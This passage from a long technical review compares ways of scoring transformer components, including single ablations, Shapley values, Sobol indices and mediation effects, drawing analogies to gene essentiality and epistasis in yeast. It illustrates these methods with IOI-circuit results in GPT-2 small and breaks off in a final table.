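If the intact model is a good reference, measurements taken in it should also predict other results. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested whether runs of the intact model predict the effects of ablating one component at a time.

One can treat every component as a lookup. An attention head computes a number for each token it can attend to, and these numbers determine how much it takes from each. An MLP computes a number for each neuron, which determines how much that neuron adds to the residual stream. Both sets of numbers depend on the residual stream, so one can split them into contributions from earlier components.

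The study's "interaction score" measures how strongly one component influences the numbers inside a later one. This differs from the interaction defined earlier, which takes four runs to measure. For a later attention head, the score is the standard deviation of the earlier component's contributions across tokens, because adding the same amount for every token would not change where the head attends. For a later MLP, it is the length of the vector of contributions to the neurons. Each component gets two totals, one summed over all later heads and the other over all later MLPs.

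Chen and colleagues calculated these totals on 1,000 sentences from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then subtracted a component's output from the input to all later attention heads, or to all later MLPs, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They measured the damage as the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, on 200 other sentences. They tested five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives rank correlations between score and damage, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

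| Parameters | Components tested | Attention, within layers | MLP, within layers | Attention, all layers | MLP, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 410 million | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 1.4 billion | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 6.9 billion | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

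The within-layer figures are the stricter test because they compare components that feed the same later layers. Each figure is an average over layers, with only five components per layer. The researchers also picked components from across the range of scores, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be in a random sample. Even so, the pattern is strong and holds in all five models.

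The results support using single scores as a guide to single ablations. But Chen and colleagues did not remove components together, and they measured how well the model predicted general text, not how well it performed a specific behaviour.

Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a large contribution does not make a component necessary for a task. In GPT-2 small, they traced which earlier heads feed the S-inhibition heads, first on IOI prompts and then on similar prompts with no repeated name. Without the repetition, duplicate-token head 3.0's share fell from 4.39% to 0.21%, and induction head 5.5's fell from 3.01% to 0.25%. Head 0.11, which is not in the published circuit, had a much larger share that barely changed, 13.86% on the first set and 14.40% on the second. They suggest that heads in the first layer contribute about the same amount whatever the task. A ranking from the IOI prompts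 alone would have put head 0.11 above both circuit heads.

### Genes that matter in nearly every background

Genetics gives some support for trusting large effects measured in one background. Quanta Magazine's *How Genetic Surprises Complicate the Old Doctrine of DNA* notes that biologists know of thousands of genes and mutations with reliably large effects, apparently regardless of the rest of the genome. It also gives the counterexample of drug resistance in HIV, where a mutation's effect can depend heavily on the virus's other mutations.

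The clearest data concern essential genes, which an organism cannot live without. *The complex role of genetic background* (Goldstein and Ehrenreich, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted 5,100 genes, one at a time, from two strains of yeast. Of these, 894 were essential in both strains and 57 in only one, so 94% of the genes essential in at least one strain were essential in both. *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast using inducible gene deletion mutants* (van Schie and van Leeuwen, 2026) summarises a later study that tested about 800 essential genes across 18 natural strains and found only 39 that at least one strain could live without.

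Estimates of how many genes are essential in only some strains vary with the method. *Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* reports that 3.5% of the reference strain's essential genes are dispensable in at least one of 16 strains. It contrasts this with 26% in another study, whose method may have left some of the genes partly working.

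Small effects in one strain are a poorer guide to effects in others. *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality* found that 45 of 175 worm genes that earlier work had classed as nonessential were essential in at least one of the three wild-type strains it tested. The transposon study found 567 yeast genes that some strains need and others do not. Only about 40 of these can be essential in the reference strain (3.5% of its roughly 1,100 essential genes), so it must be able to live without the rest.

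The effects of gene disruptions on measured quantities are less consistent across genetic backgrounds than their effects on survival, which is an all-or-nothing trait. Goldstein and Ehrenreich estimate that 15% to 32% of gene disruptions have effects that vary between backgrounds. Among disruptions with any measurable effect, the estimates are as high as 74% to 89%.

By analogy with these yeast experiments, a head with a large score in the intact model will probably matter in other working states, though perhaps to a different degree. A score near zero is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. The analogy does not extend to heavily ablated networks, because every yeast strain was alive before the deletion, while a network with many heads missing may already have lost the behaviour being measured.

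### Other states and narrower claims

The main objection to single-reference scores is that a score may be correct for its reference state but useless for predicting effects in any other state. For example, someone who knew only how the PDZ mutation T-2F affects the wild type would get even the direction of its effect wrong when the two other mutations are present.

A deployed model's weights are fixed, but the activity of its components changes with every prompt, and a head that contributes nothing on some kinds of text is in effect switched off there. The argument that scores should describe the model as deployed therefore supports measuring them on the text that users actually supply. Template prompts such as those in the IOI task are a narrow sample, and applying scores measured on them to ordinary use requires further justification.

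Researchers also often use scores outside the state in which they measured them. They may include a component in a circuit because of its score in the intact model, but the faithfulness check then runs that circuit with everything else ablated. For the IOI circuit, this meant running 26 heads with the other 118 ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda deal with this by separating exploration from confirmation. They use single patches on narrowly different prompts to suggest a circuit. To confirm it, they vary the prompts widely, noise all the components outside the circuit at once and check that the behaviour persists.

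The usual reply to the objection is to keep the score but narrow the claim, as biologists have done with essential genes. *Recent advances in the characterization of essential genes* holds that a gene is essential only relative to a precisely defined environment. For head 9.9, the narrow claim is that, with every other component of GPT-2 small running normally, replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.29 over 1,000 IOI prompts. This is true even though the model has backup heads. But it does not imply that the head is unimportant, or that removing it would lower the logit difference by the same amount if the other name movers were missing.

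A score measured in the intact model is enough for someone who wants to describe how that model runs on particular text. It is less useful to someone who plans to change the model, for example by disabling two heads at once or training it further. They would have to measure the component again in the changed model, or show that its effect hardly depends on the parts they changed.

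## The case for averaging a component's effect over contexts

Some researchers measure each component's effect in many states of the other components and report the average. Poelwijk and colleagues defend this approach for protein mutations, arguing that people usually mutate a protein to learn something that transfers to other proteins, and that the averaged effect measures how well it transfers.

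Unlike single-ablation scores, averaged scores also add up to the pair's actual effect for both the redundant and the dependent toy pairs.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide what a team earns among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. To apply his answer to a network, let v(S) be the network's score when the components in the set S run normally and all the others are ablated. Start with everything ablated, switch the components on one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in score when it comes on. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n components,

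value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come on before i.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list the four axioms behind this formula:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to what the whole team achieves.
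- *Symmetry*: two components get the same value if exchanging one for the other never changes the score.
- *Dummy*: a component that never changes the score gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if the score is the sum of two scores, such as results on two tests, each component's value is the sum of its values on the two.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies all four axioms. The background-averaged effect, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, satisfies all of them except efficiency. The Banzhaf value gives every background the same weight, while the Shapley value gives the same total weight to every possible number of active components.

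In a large network, the two averages put most of their weight on different backgrounds. For a head in GPT-2 small, equal weighting puts about 95% of the weight on backgrounds in which 60 to 83 of the other 143 heads are active. The Shapley value puts about a tenth of its weight on backgrounds with at most 14 heads missing, including 1/144 on the intact model.

Efficiency, the requirement that shares add up to the total, matters when dividing money because the amount is fixed. It is less clear why importance scores should add up to a model's performance. Experiments cannot settle which definition of importance to choose because, as Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) point out in *Variable importance without impossible data*, there are no known true attributions to compare the definitions against.

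### Three components in full

Suppose a behaviour requires component C and at least one of A and B. For example, C might be an S-inhibition head, and A and B two interchangeable name movers. The score is 1 when only A and C are on, only B and C are on, or all three are on, and 0 in the other five states.

| Other components on | Shapley weight | Equal weight | Effect of A | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
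| None | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| C only (for A) or A only (for C) | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each effect by its Shapley weight and adding the results gives 1/6 for A and 2/3 for C. B has the same value as A, so the three values sum to 1. Equal weights give 1/4 each for A and B and 3/4 for C, which sum to 1.25. The bottom row alone gives the ordinary ablation scores, which are 0 for A and B and 1 for C.

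Another route to the same numbers goes through Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe the dividend of a set as the contribution that belongs to the whole set and to no smaller group within it. For a pair and for three components,

dividend of A and C = v(AC) − v(A) − v(C) + v(none) = 1

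dividend of A, B and C = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none) = −1

The pair B and C also has a dividend of 1, the three-way dividend is −1, and all the others are zero. The negative dividend cancels the double counting when all three components are on. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set, so A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The equal-weight average also gives each member half of a two-way dividend, but only a quarter of a three-way one. The two averages therefore agree unless three or more components interact.

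Dividends are themselves single-reference effects, with the fully ablated network as the reference. A *Shapley interaction index* instead averages the interaction of a pair over the states of all other components, with the same total weight for each number of active components. Game theorists give redundant pairs a negative sign, as in the dividend formula. With the sign used for losses, where redundancy is positive, the results are:

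| Pair | Third component on | Third component off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A and C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B and C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Because B compensates for A, four runs that start from the intact model would show no interaction between A and C, even though A has no effect without C. Averaging over contexts has the advantage of revealing this dependence.

### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

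Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a network's output into a constant, a term for each component, a term for each pair, and so on. A component's term is the average output for each of its states, minus the constant. A pair's term is the average output for each combination of the two components' states, minus the constant and the two single terms. If the components switch on and off independently, the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output. If each component is also on half the time, the terms are those of the Walsh-Hadamard transform.

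Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, summarise the result for each component:

first-order index = variance of the component's own term / variance of the output

total index = variance of all terms that include the component / variance of the output

According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), an input has no interactions if its first-order and total indices are similar, and strong interactions if the gap between them is large. For a component that is on half the time, the numerator of the first-order index is a quarter of the squared average effect, and the numerator of the total index is a quarter of the average squared effect. The difference is a quarter of the variance of the component's effect across backgrounds, so the two indices are equal only when the effect is the same in every background.

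In the example, the output has a variance of 15/64. A's effects are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so its average effect and average squared effect are both 1/4. This gives A a first-order index of 1/15 and a total index of 4/15.

| Measure | A or B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when ablated in the intact model | 0 | 1 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value of the score | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.07 | 0.60 |
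| Total Sobol index | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Shapley share of the variance | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The last row applies the Shapley formula to the variance that each set of components explains. Owen and Prieur show that, for independent inputs, each component's resulting share lies between its two Sobol indices. This share is never negative, so unlike the Shapley value of the score, it cannot be used to distinguish helpful components from harmful ones.

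### Averages measured in real networks

Computing an exact average requires all 2ⁿ combinations of present and missing components, so for large networks researchers sample random orders of the components instead. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) did this for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter detects one pattern wherever it occurs in an image, and the output of each missing filter was replaced with its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

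Ghorbani and Zou also compared their Shapley values with single-ablation scores on four image classes. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing those with the highest single-ablation scores. This is good evidence for using averages to choose a group of components to remove together, since single ablations never test joint removal. In a second network, which classified faces by gender, they removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on a balanced test set. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining.

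In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues scored the experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. Each of its 32 layers has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks two of them for each token. Sampling 1,000 orders of the 256 experts took just under nine days on one GPU. They then removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which its accuracy was normally about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing one high-scoring expert lowered it by a similar amount, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. They acknowledge that individual scores can't be used to tell whether two units do the same job.

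With only a few players, no sampling is necessary. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, split each attention head into three. A head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token it can attend to, which determines where it attends. It then copies information from the *values* of those tokens. Each of the three can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which makes eight combinations. Writing s(QK) for the head's score when only the query and key are clean, and so on, the Shapley value of the query is

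⅓[s(Q) − s(none)] + ⅙[s(QK) − s(K)] + ⅙[s(QV) − s(V)] + ⅓[s(QKV) − s(KV)]

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, most of the name movers' score came from their queries, while the S-inhibition heads depended mainly on their keys. The first result fits the published circuit, in which S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend. The calculation is exact, but the score measures how well a head's output lines up with a direction that separates the two answers, not how the model's answer changes when the head is ablated.

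The choice of v can matter as much as the weights. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scored GPT-2's heads with a Shapley formula that includes interactions only between pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.0. However, v was the entropy of the positions the heads attend to, which measures how varied their attention is, not how well the model performs. The pair term also has the opposite sign from the study's own general formula, so a head scores higher if its attention duplicates that of other heads. The pruning result is therefore weak evidence for Shapley values as measures of behaviour.

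### Cancellation, broken networks and cost

An average can be zero for a component that matters in every context. To explain how their formula accounts for interactions, Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. But if the help and harm are equally large, both neurons get a Shapley value of zero. Sobol indices show the problem, because each neuron has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Averages also don't distinguish backups from links in a chain, as the toy pairs showed. Anyone who reports an average should therefore also report how much the effect varies.

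Another objection is that most of the averaged states never occur in use. Mase and colleagues make this objection about inputs to prediction models. Mixing variables from different people can produce someone who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and a model's prediction for that person may be meaningless. They cite research in which an algorithm that treated real people unfairly appeared fair because of its predictions for artificial cases. Partly ablating a network poses a similar risk, because its later components receive inputs unlike any that occurred in training.

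The objection is weaker for networks trained with dropout, because dropout switches off random parts of the network throughout training. Ghorbani and Zou trained a version of their face classifier with each filter switched off half the time. The filters' Shapley values were closer to zero, and the network withstood the removal of high-value filters better, although removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

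Averaging over contexts takes less computation than the 2ⁿ on-off states suggest, because the error of a sampled average depends on the number of samples and how much the effect varies between backgrounds. Interactions are harder to estimate because there are so many. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied 96 heads of Llama 3.1 8B at a time, which have about 8 × 10²⁸ on-off combinations. They measured 5,000 random combinations in about two and a half hours on one GPU. To estimate the rest, they assumed that few interactions matter and that large groups interact mainly where smaller groups within them do. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

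### Upstream and downstream players

The symmetry axiom ignores the order of a transformer's layers. In the three-component example, suppose C lies upstream of A and B. If C always comes on first, it adds nothing by itself, and A and B each get half the credit. If C always comes on last, it gets all the credit. C's Shapley value of 2/3 averages over all orders, regardless of which way information flows.

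What "on" means for a component also depends on which other components are on. If the heads upstream of a name mover are missing, the name mover still runs, but on different input. Mase and colleagues describe the general problem that an identified cause may itself be the effect of an earlier one, and it is unclear how to divide credit between them.

Saurez and colleagues handle this by explicitly using the order of the layers. They first score each component's direct contribution to the answer, then work back from the last layer, crediting earlier components for what they supply to later ones. A head that matters only because it changes a later head's query can still get a high score. This fits the architecture better than treating heads as interchangeable, but the total no longer follows from Shapley's axioms applied to the whole network.

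### Choosing the contexts

Defenders of averaging can answer many of these objections by choosing a suitable set of contexts and stating it. In the three-component example, the choice changes the scores considerably:

| Contexts | Average effect of A or B | Average effect of C |
|---|---|---|
| All other components on | 0 | 1 |
| Each other component on 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Each other component on half the time | 0.25 | 0.75 |
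| All other components off | 0 | 0 |
| Only states in which the behaviour works before the removal | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row is the ordinary ablation score, which uses the intact model as its only context. The last row follows a suggestion by Poelwijk and colleagues to average over systems that keep the function of interest. This average also distinguishes the toy pairs, giving 0.5 to each redundant component and 1 to each link in a chain. Ghorbani and Zou do something similar to save time. Once a partly ablated network's performance falls below a threshold, they count all further effects as zero. These zeros remain in the average, but any nonzero effects come from networks that still work to some degree.

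The replacement value is also part of the context. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to fill in a missing input: a fixed baseline, a draw from its usual values, and a draw from the values it takes when the remaining inputs are as observed. For components, the first corresponds to zero or mean ablation and the second to resample ablation. The third would draw replacements only from prompts on which the remaining components behave similarly. Butler and colleagues set missing heads to zero but scale up the combined output of the remaining heads in the layer to compensate.

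One could avoid artificial states by using only observed ones. Mase and colleagues do this for input variables with a method called Cohort Shapley, which compares groups of real cases that resemble the target case on some variables. The drawback is that correlated variables share credit. In an example from Owen and Prieur, the output equals one variable, but a second variable with correlation ρ to the first still gets a share of ρ²/2, or 0.32 when ρ is 0.8. Mase and colleagues consider this desirable in studies of fairness, where an algorithm may not receive a person's race as an input but still use information associated with it. For network components it is a serious defect, because a head could get credit just for being active at the same time as the head that produces the effect, which is the error ablation is meant to rule out.

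In a few models, components switch off in ordinary use. Mixtral's router selects two of the eight experts in each layer for each token, so each expert always runs with most of the others inactive, and a researcher could average over the combinations the router selects. GPT-2 small runs all its heads on every input, so the researcher has to choose the contexts based on the intended use. For example, someone who plans to disable up to three heads needs to know each head's effect with up to two others missing, and the largest effect may matter more than the average.

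## The case for measuring interactions directly

A researcher can measure how one component's effect changes with the state of another and treat that change as the result, instead of choosing one background or averaging over many. Geneticists have done this for decades because it helps them find genes with related functions.

### Double mutants in yeast

Most genes seem dispensable when tested one at a time. In baker's yeast, only about 1,000 of roughly 6,000 genes are essential under standard laboratory conditions. But losing certain pairs of the remaining genes is fatal, even though losing either gene alone is not. This effect is called synthetic lethality, and the geneticist Calvin Bridges first noticed it in fruit flies in 1922. Doctors now use it to treat cancer. Tumours that have lost the gene BRCA1 or BRCA2 repair their DNA poorly and depend on an enzyme called PARP. Drugs that block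 PARP can kill these tumours while doing much less harm to healthy cells, which can still use BRCA1 and BRCA2 to repair their DNA.

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested most pairs of yeast genes. They crossed strains that each carried one mutation to make more than 23 million double mutants, covering 5,416 genes. For essential genes, which yeast can't live without, they used versions that work only partly at the chosen temperature. They then compared how well each double mutant grew with the growth predicted from its two single mutants. For about 550,000 pairs, the double mutant grew worse than predicted, and for about 350,000 it grew better.

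Geneticists call an interaction negative when a double mutant grows worse than predicted. When interactions between network components are measured by loss, the same kind of interaction is positive, because removing both components raises the loss more than predicted. An attention head and its backup interact this way.

The average yeast gene interacted with only about 3% of the genes tested with it, but these interactions greatly change which genes appear to matter. Costanzo and colleagues found about 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes that yeast could not survive losing together (synthetic lethal pairs). About 3,300 genes that normal yeast can live without became essential when one other gene was missing.

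The researchers also used the map to learn what some genes do. A gene's interaction profile is the list of all its interactions, and genes that work together tend to have similar profiles. By grouping similar profiles, all derived from growth measurements, Costanzo and colleagues recovered known protein complexes, then broader processes such as DNA repair, then parts of the cell such as the nucleus. One essential gene of unknown function had a profile like those of genes that cut and finish the ends of messenger RNA. Laboratory tests confirmed that mutants of this gene process those ends poorly, and the researchers named it IPA1. Six other poorly understood genes had such similar profiles that they appeared to belong to a single pathway, which further tests linked to the uptake of certain amino acids.

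A single interaction is harder to interpret. About 80% of the protein complexes made mostly of essential genes had an excess of worse-than-predicted pairs among their own members. These members work together rather than backing each other up, and the cell tolerates slight damage to one better than slight damage to two. According to *Commensurate distances and similar motifs in genetic congruence and protein interaction networks*, the genes in such pairs may act either in parallel pathways that compensate for each other or in the same essential process. Better-than-predicted pairs of essential genes often had no shared function. For example, a mutation that slows cell division can hide the growth defect that a second mutation would otherwise cause.

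A pairwise interaction is also measured against a single reference, so measuring interactions does not remove the need to choose a background. Costanzo and colleagues mapped interactions in one strain under one set of conditions, and they expect other strains and conditions to reveal more interactions for the roughly 1,000 genes that showed few.

### Causes that single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to explain why neural networks need tests on more than one component. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the break. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. They call it *preemption* if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment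 later.

Overdetermination can arise in a network through saturation. If either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum, and both are active, removing one barely changes the third. Ablating them one at a time therefore makes both look unimportant. Mueller also imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help predict the names of countries. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would reveal the difference.

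Mueller uses backup heads as an example of preemption, which is easier to investigate than overdetermination. Because backups are usually imperfect, a single ablation can still identify the main component. A researcher can then keep that component ablated and retest the others. With overdetermination, single ablations don't identify a component to start from, so detecting the overdetermination may require a search over sets of components.

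Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a faster search, because the misses would not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will keep missing the same kinds. Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and inserting its active value where it is not, and keeping the component if either test has an effect. This takes less compute than testing every combination. For pairs of prompts, the two tests are called noising and denoising.

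Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that do similar jobs often add up, in which case each component has a measurable effect of its own. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much per-component scores miss.

### Four runs and three effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a theory of what single scores contain and measurements on several models. They use causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. The cause is the change from a corrupted prompt to a clean one, and the route they study runs through one component, M.

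Any information that doesn't pass through M reaches later layers by a *bypass*. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream that enters its layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Write Y(clean, corrupted) for the model's score when the bypass comes from the clean prompt and M's output comes from the corrupted one. The other three runs follow the same pattern. The *natural indirect effect* (NIE) is the noising score:

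NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The *pure indirect effect* (PIE) is the denoising score:

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The *mediated interaction* (INT) is the difference between them:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

So NIE = PIE + INT, by simple algebra. The substance lies in what each term measures. In the denoising run the bypass keeps its corrupted values, so any change in the output must have travelled through M. The PIE is therefore the effect of M alone. In the noising run the bypass carries clean information, which later layers combine with M's output, and the score includes the result of that combination. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers have often read noising scores as though they were PIEs. (Names vary: Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect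 effect in 2001, defined it as what is here the PIE.)

The full change in score between the two prompts also includes the *pure direct effect* (PDE), which is the effect of restoring the bypass while M stays corrupted:

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

The redundant and dependent toy pairs show how the terms behave when M is one member of each pair and the bypass carries the other.

| | Either one suffices | Both needed |
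|---|---|---|
| Y(clean, clean) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(clean, corrupted) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(corrupted, clean) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(corrupted, corrupted) | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 0 | 1 |
| PIE | 1 | 0 |
| PDE | 1 | 0 |
| INT | −1 | +1 |

INT measures how much the rest of the model adds to a component M's effect. If M is redundant, its INT is negative because the clean bypass makes it less useful. M's interaction with the rest of the model is the denoising score minus the noising score, which measures how much more M matters when the rest is gone. This equals −INT, so it is positive for a redundant component.

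In these four runs, the score drops only when both causes are absent, whether the case is one of overdetermination or preemption. Telling the two apart requires checking inside the model whether the second component's output changes after the first is removed.

### When interactions are small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of INT. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the resulting residual stream into the final score. Then

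INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ)

H̄ is the average of Ψ's second derivatives, which measure its curvature, over the region between the four runs. The formula comes from moving M and the bypass gradually from their corrupted values to their clean ones. The NIE adds up the slope in M's direction while the bypass is clean, and the PIE adds up the same slope while the bypass is corrupted. They differ only to the extent that the slope changes as the bypass moves, which is the change the second derivatives measure.

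For example, suppose the final score is the product of two numbers. M raises the first from 3 to 5, and the bypass raises the second from 2 to 6. M's effect is 5 × 6 − 3 × 6 = 12 with a clean bypass and 5 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 4 with a corrupted one, so INT is 8. This equals the change in M (2) times the change in the bypass (4) times the curvature of a product (1). If the score were the sum of the two numbers, M's effect would be 2 either way and INT would be zero.

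INT is therefore small if the two prompts barely change M, if they barely change the bypass, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

They then ranked all the heads of several models by NIE and by PIE, and compared the two rankings. The table gives rank correlations.

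| Task | Change between the two prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | Start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

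In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. A gender-bias task fell between these extremes, at 0.603. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the clearest comparison because they differ only in the corrupted prompt. Rank correlations give the order of heads with almost no effect as much weight as the order of the important ones, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that the two methods disagree about which heads matter most.

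Interactions were mostly absent from models compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use such models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models. INT was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs in 99 of them. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each step reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of separate changes usually add. A method can therefore do well on compiled models without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained ones.

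### Heads missing from each ranking

Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each group of heads in the IOI circuit does, so we can use the circuit to see which heads differ in rank from one ranking to another. The table gives average effects, in logit difference, over 1,000 prompt pairs with three unrelated names, and ranks among the 144 heads.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
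|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

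Noising ranks head 9.6, one of the three name movers, third from the bottom, among the heads that harm the task. Denoising ranks head 8.6 near the bottom, although noising ranks it first. Both methods rank the two negative name movers last.

The published circuit has 26 heads. If a researcher keeps the 26 highest-scoring heads from each ranking, the NIE list includes 19 of the published heads, missing name mover 9.6, four of the backups and the two negative name movers. The PIE list includes 14 and misses eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Together the lists contain 23 of the 26, along with up to 19 heads from outside the circuit. The three still missing (10.7, 11.10 and 11.2) have large negative scores, so a ranking by absolute size would place them near the top. On this task, two sweeps that take little compute find nearly every head in the circuit without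 a search over combinations.

Choosing prompts that make INT small does not solve the problem. When the two names are swapped, the NIE and PIE rankings nearly agree, but both versions of the prompt still contain a repeated name. Swapping therefore hardly tests the heads that detect repetition, and all four induction heads, including head 5.5, fall out of the top 26 in the NIE ranking.

INT also partly indicates a head's role. Name movers have a negative INT, and so do most of the backups. Heads that supply information to others have a positive INT and a PIE near zero, because their output is of little use unless later heads can act on it. The negative name movers combine a positive INT with a strongly negative PIE. But these are averages, and individual prompts vary widely. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than the average. INT also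 summarises a head's relationship with the rest of the model, so it can't identify which head depends on which. For example, only some of the backups have a larger effect when the name movers are missing, and the sign of INT does not predict which.

### Pairs and larger sets

Researchers usually ablate components one at a time but build or remove circuits as sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a theorem that relates the two. The loss from patching a set of components together equals the sum of their separate NIEs, plus an interaction for every pair in the set, plus one for every group of three, and so on up to the whole set. For three components,

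loss(ABC) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + NIE(C) + xINT(AB) + xINT(AC) + xINT(BC) + xINT(ABC)

The letters in brackets are the patched components. The *cross-interaction* of a pair, xINT(AB), is the interaction defined earlier, with the same sign. The three-way term is whatever the single effects and pairs leave unexplained:

xINT(ABC) = loss(ABC) − loss(AB) − loss(AC) − loss(BC) + NIE(A) + NIE(B) + NIE(C)

These correspond to single-reference epistasis terms in genetics, with the intact model as the wild type. The theorem holds for any network because each new term is defined as the remainder after the lower-order terms, so it doesn't guarantee that the higher-order terms are small. In the earlier example, a behaviour needs C and at least one of A and B. The NIEs of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 1. The pair A and B has an interaction of +1, the other pairs have none, and the three-way term is −1, so the total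 loss is 1. The dependence between A and C appears only in the three-way term. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms.

The theorem also applies to the faithfulness check, which ablates every head outside a circuit at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the loss in logit difference for four states of GPT-2 small on the IOI task:

| | Other 118 heads running | Other 118 heads patched |
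|---|---|---|
| Circuit's 26 heads running | 0 | 1.44 |
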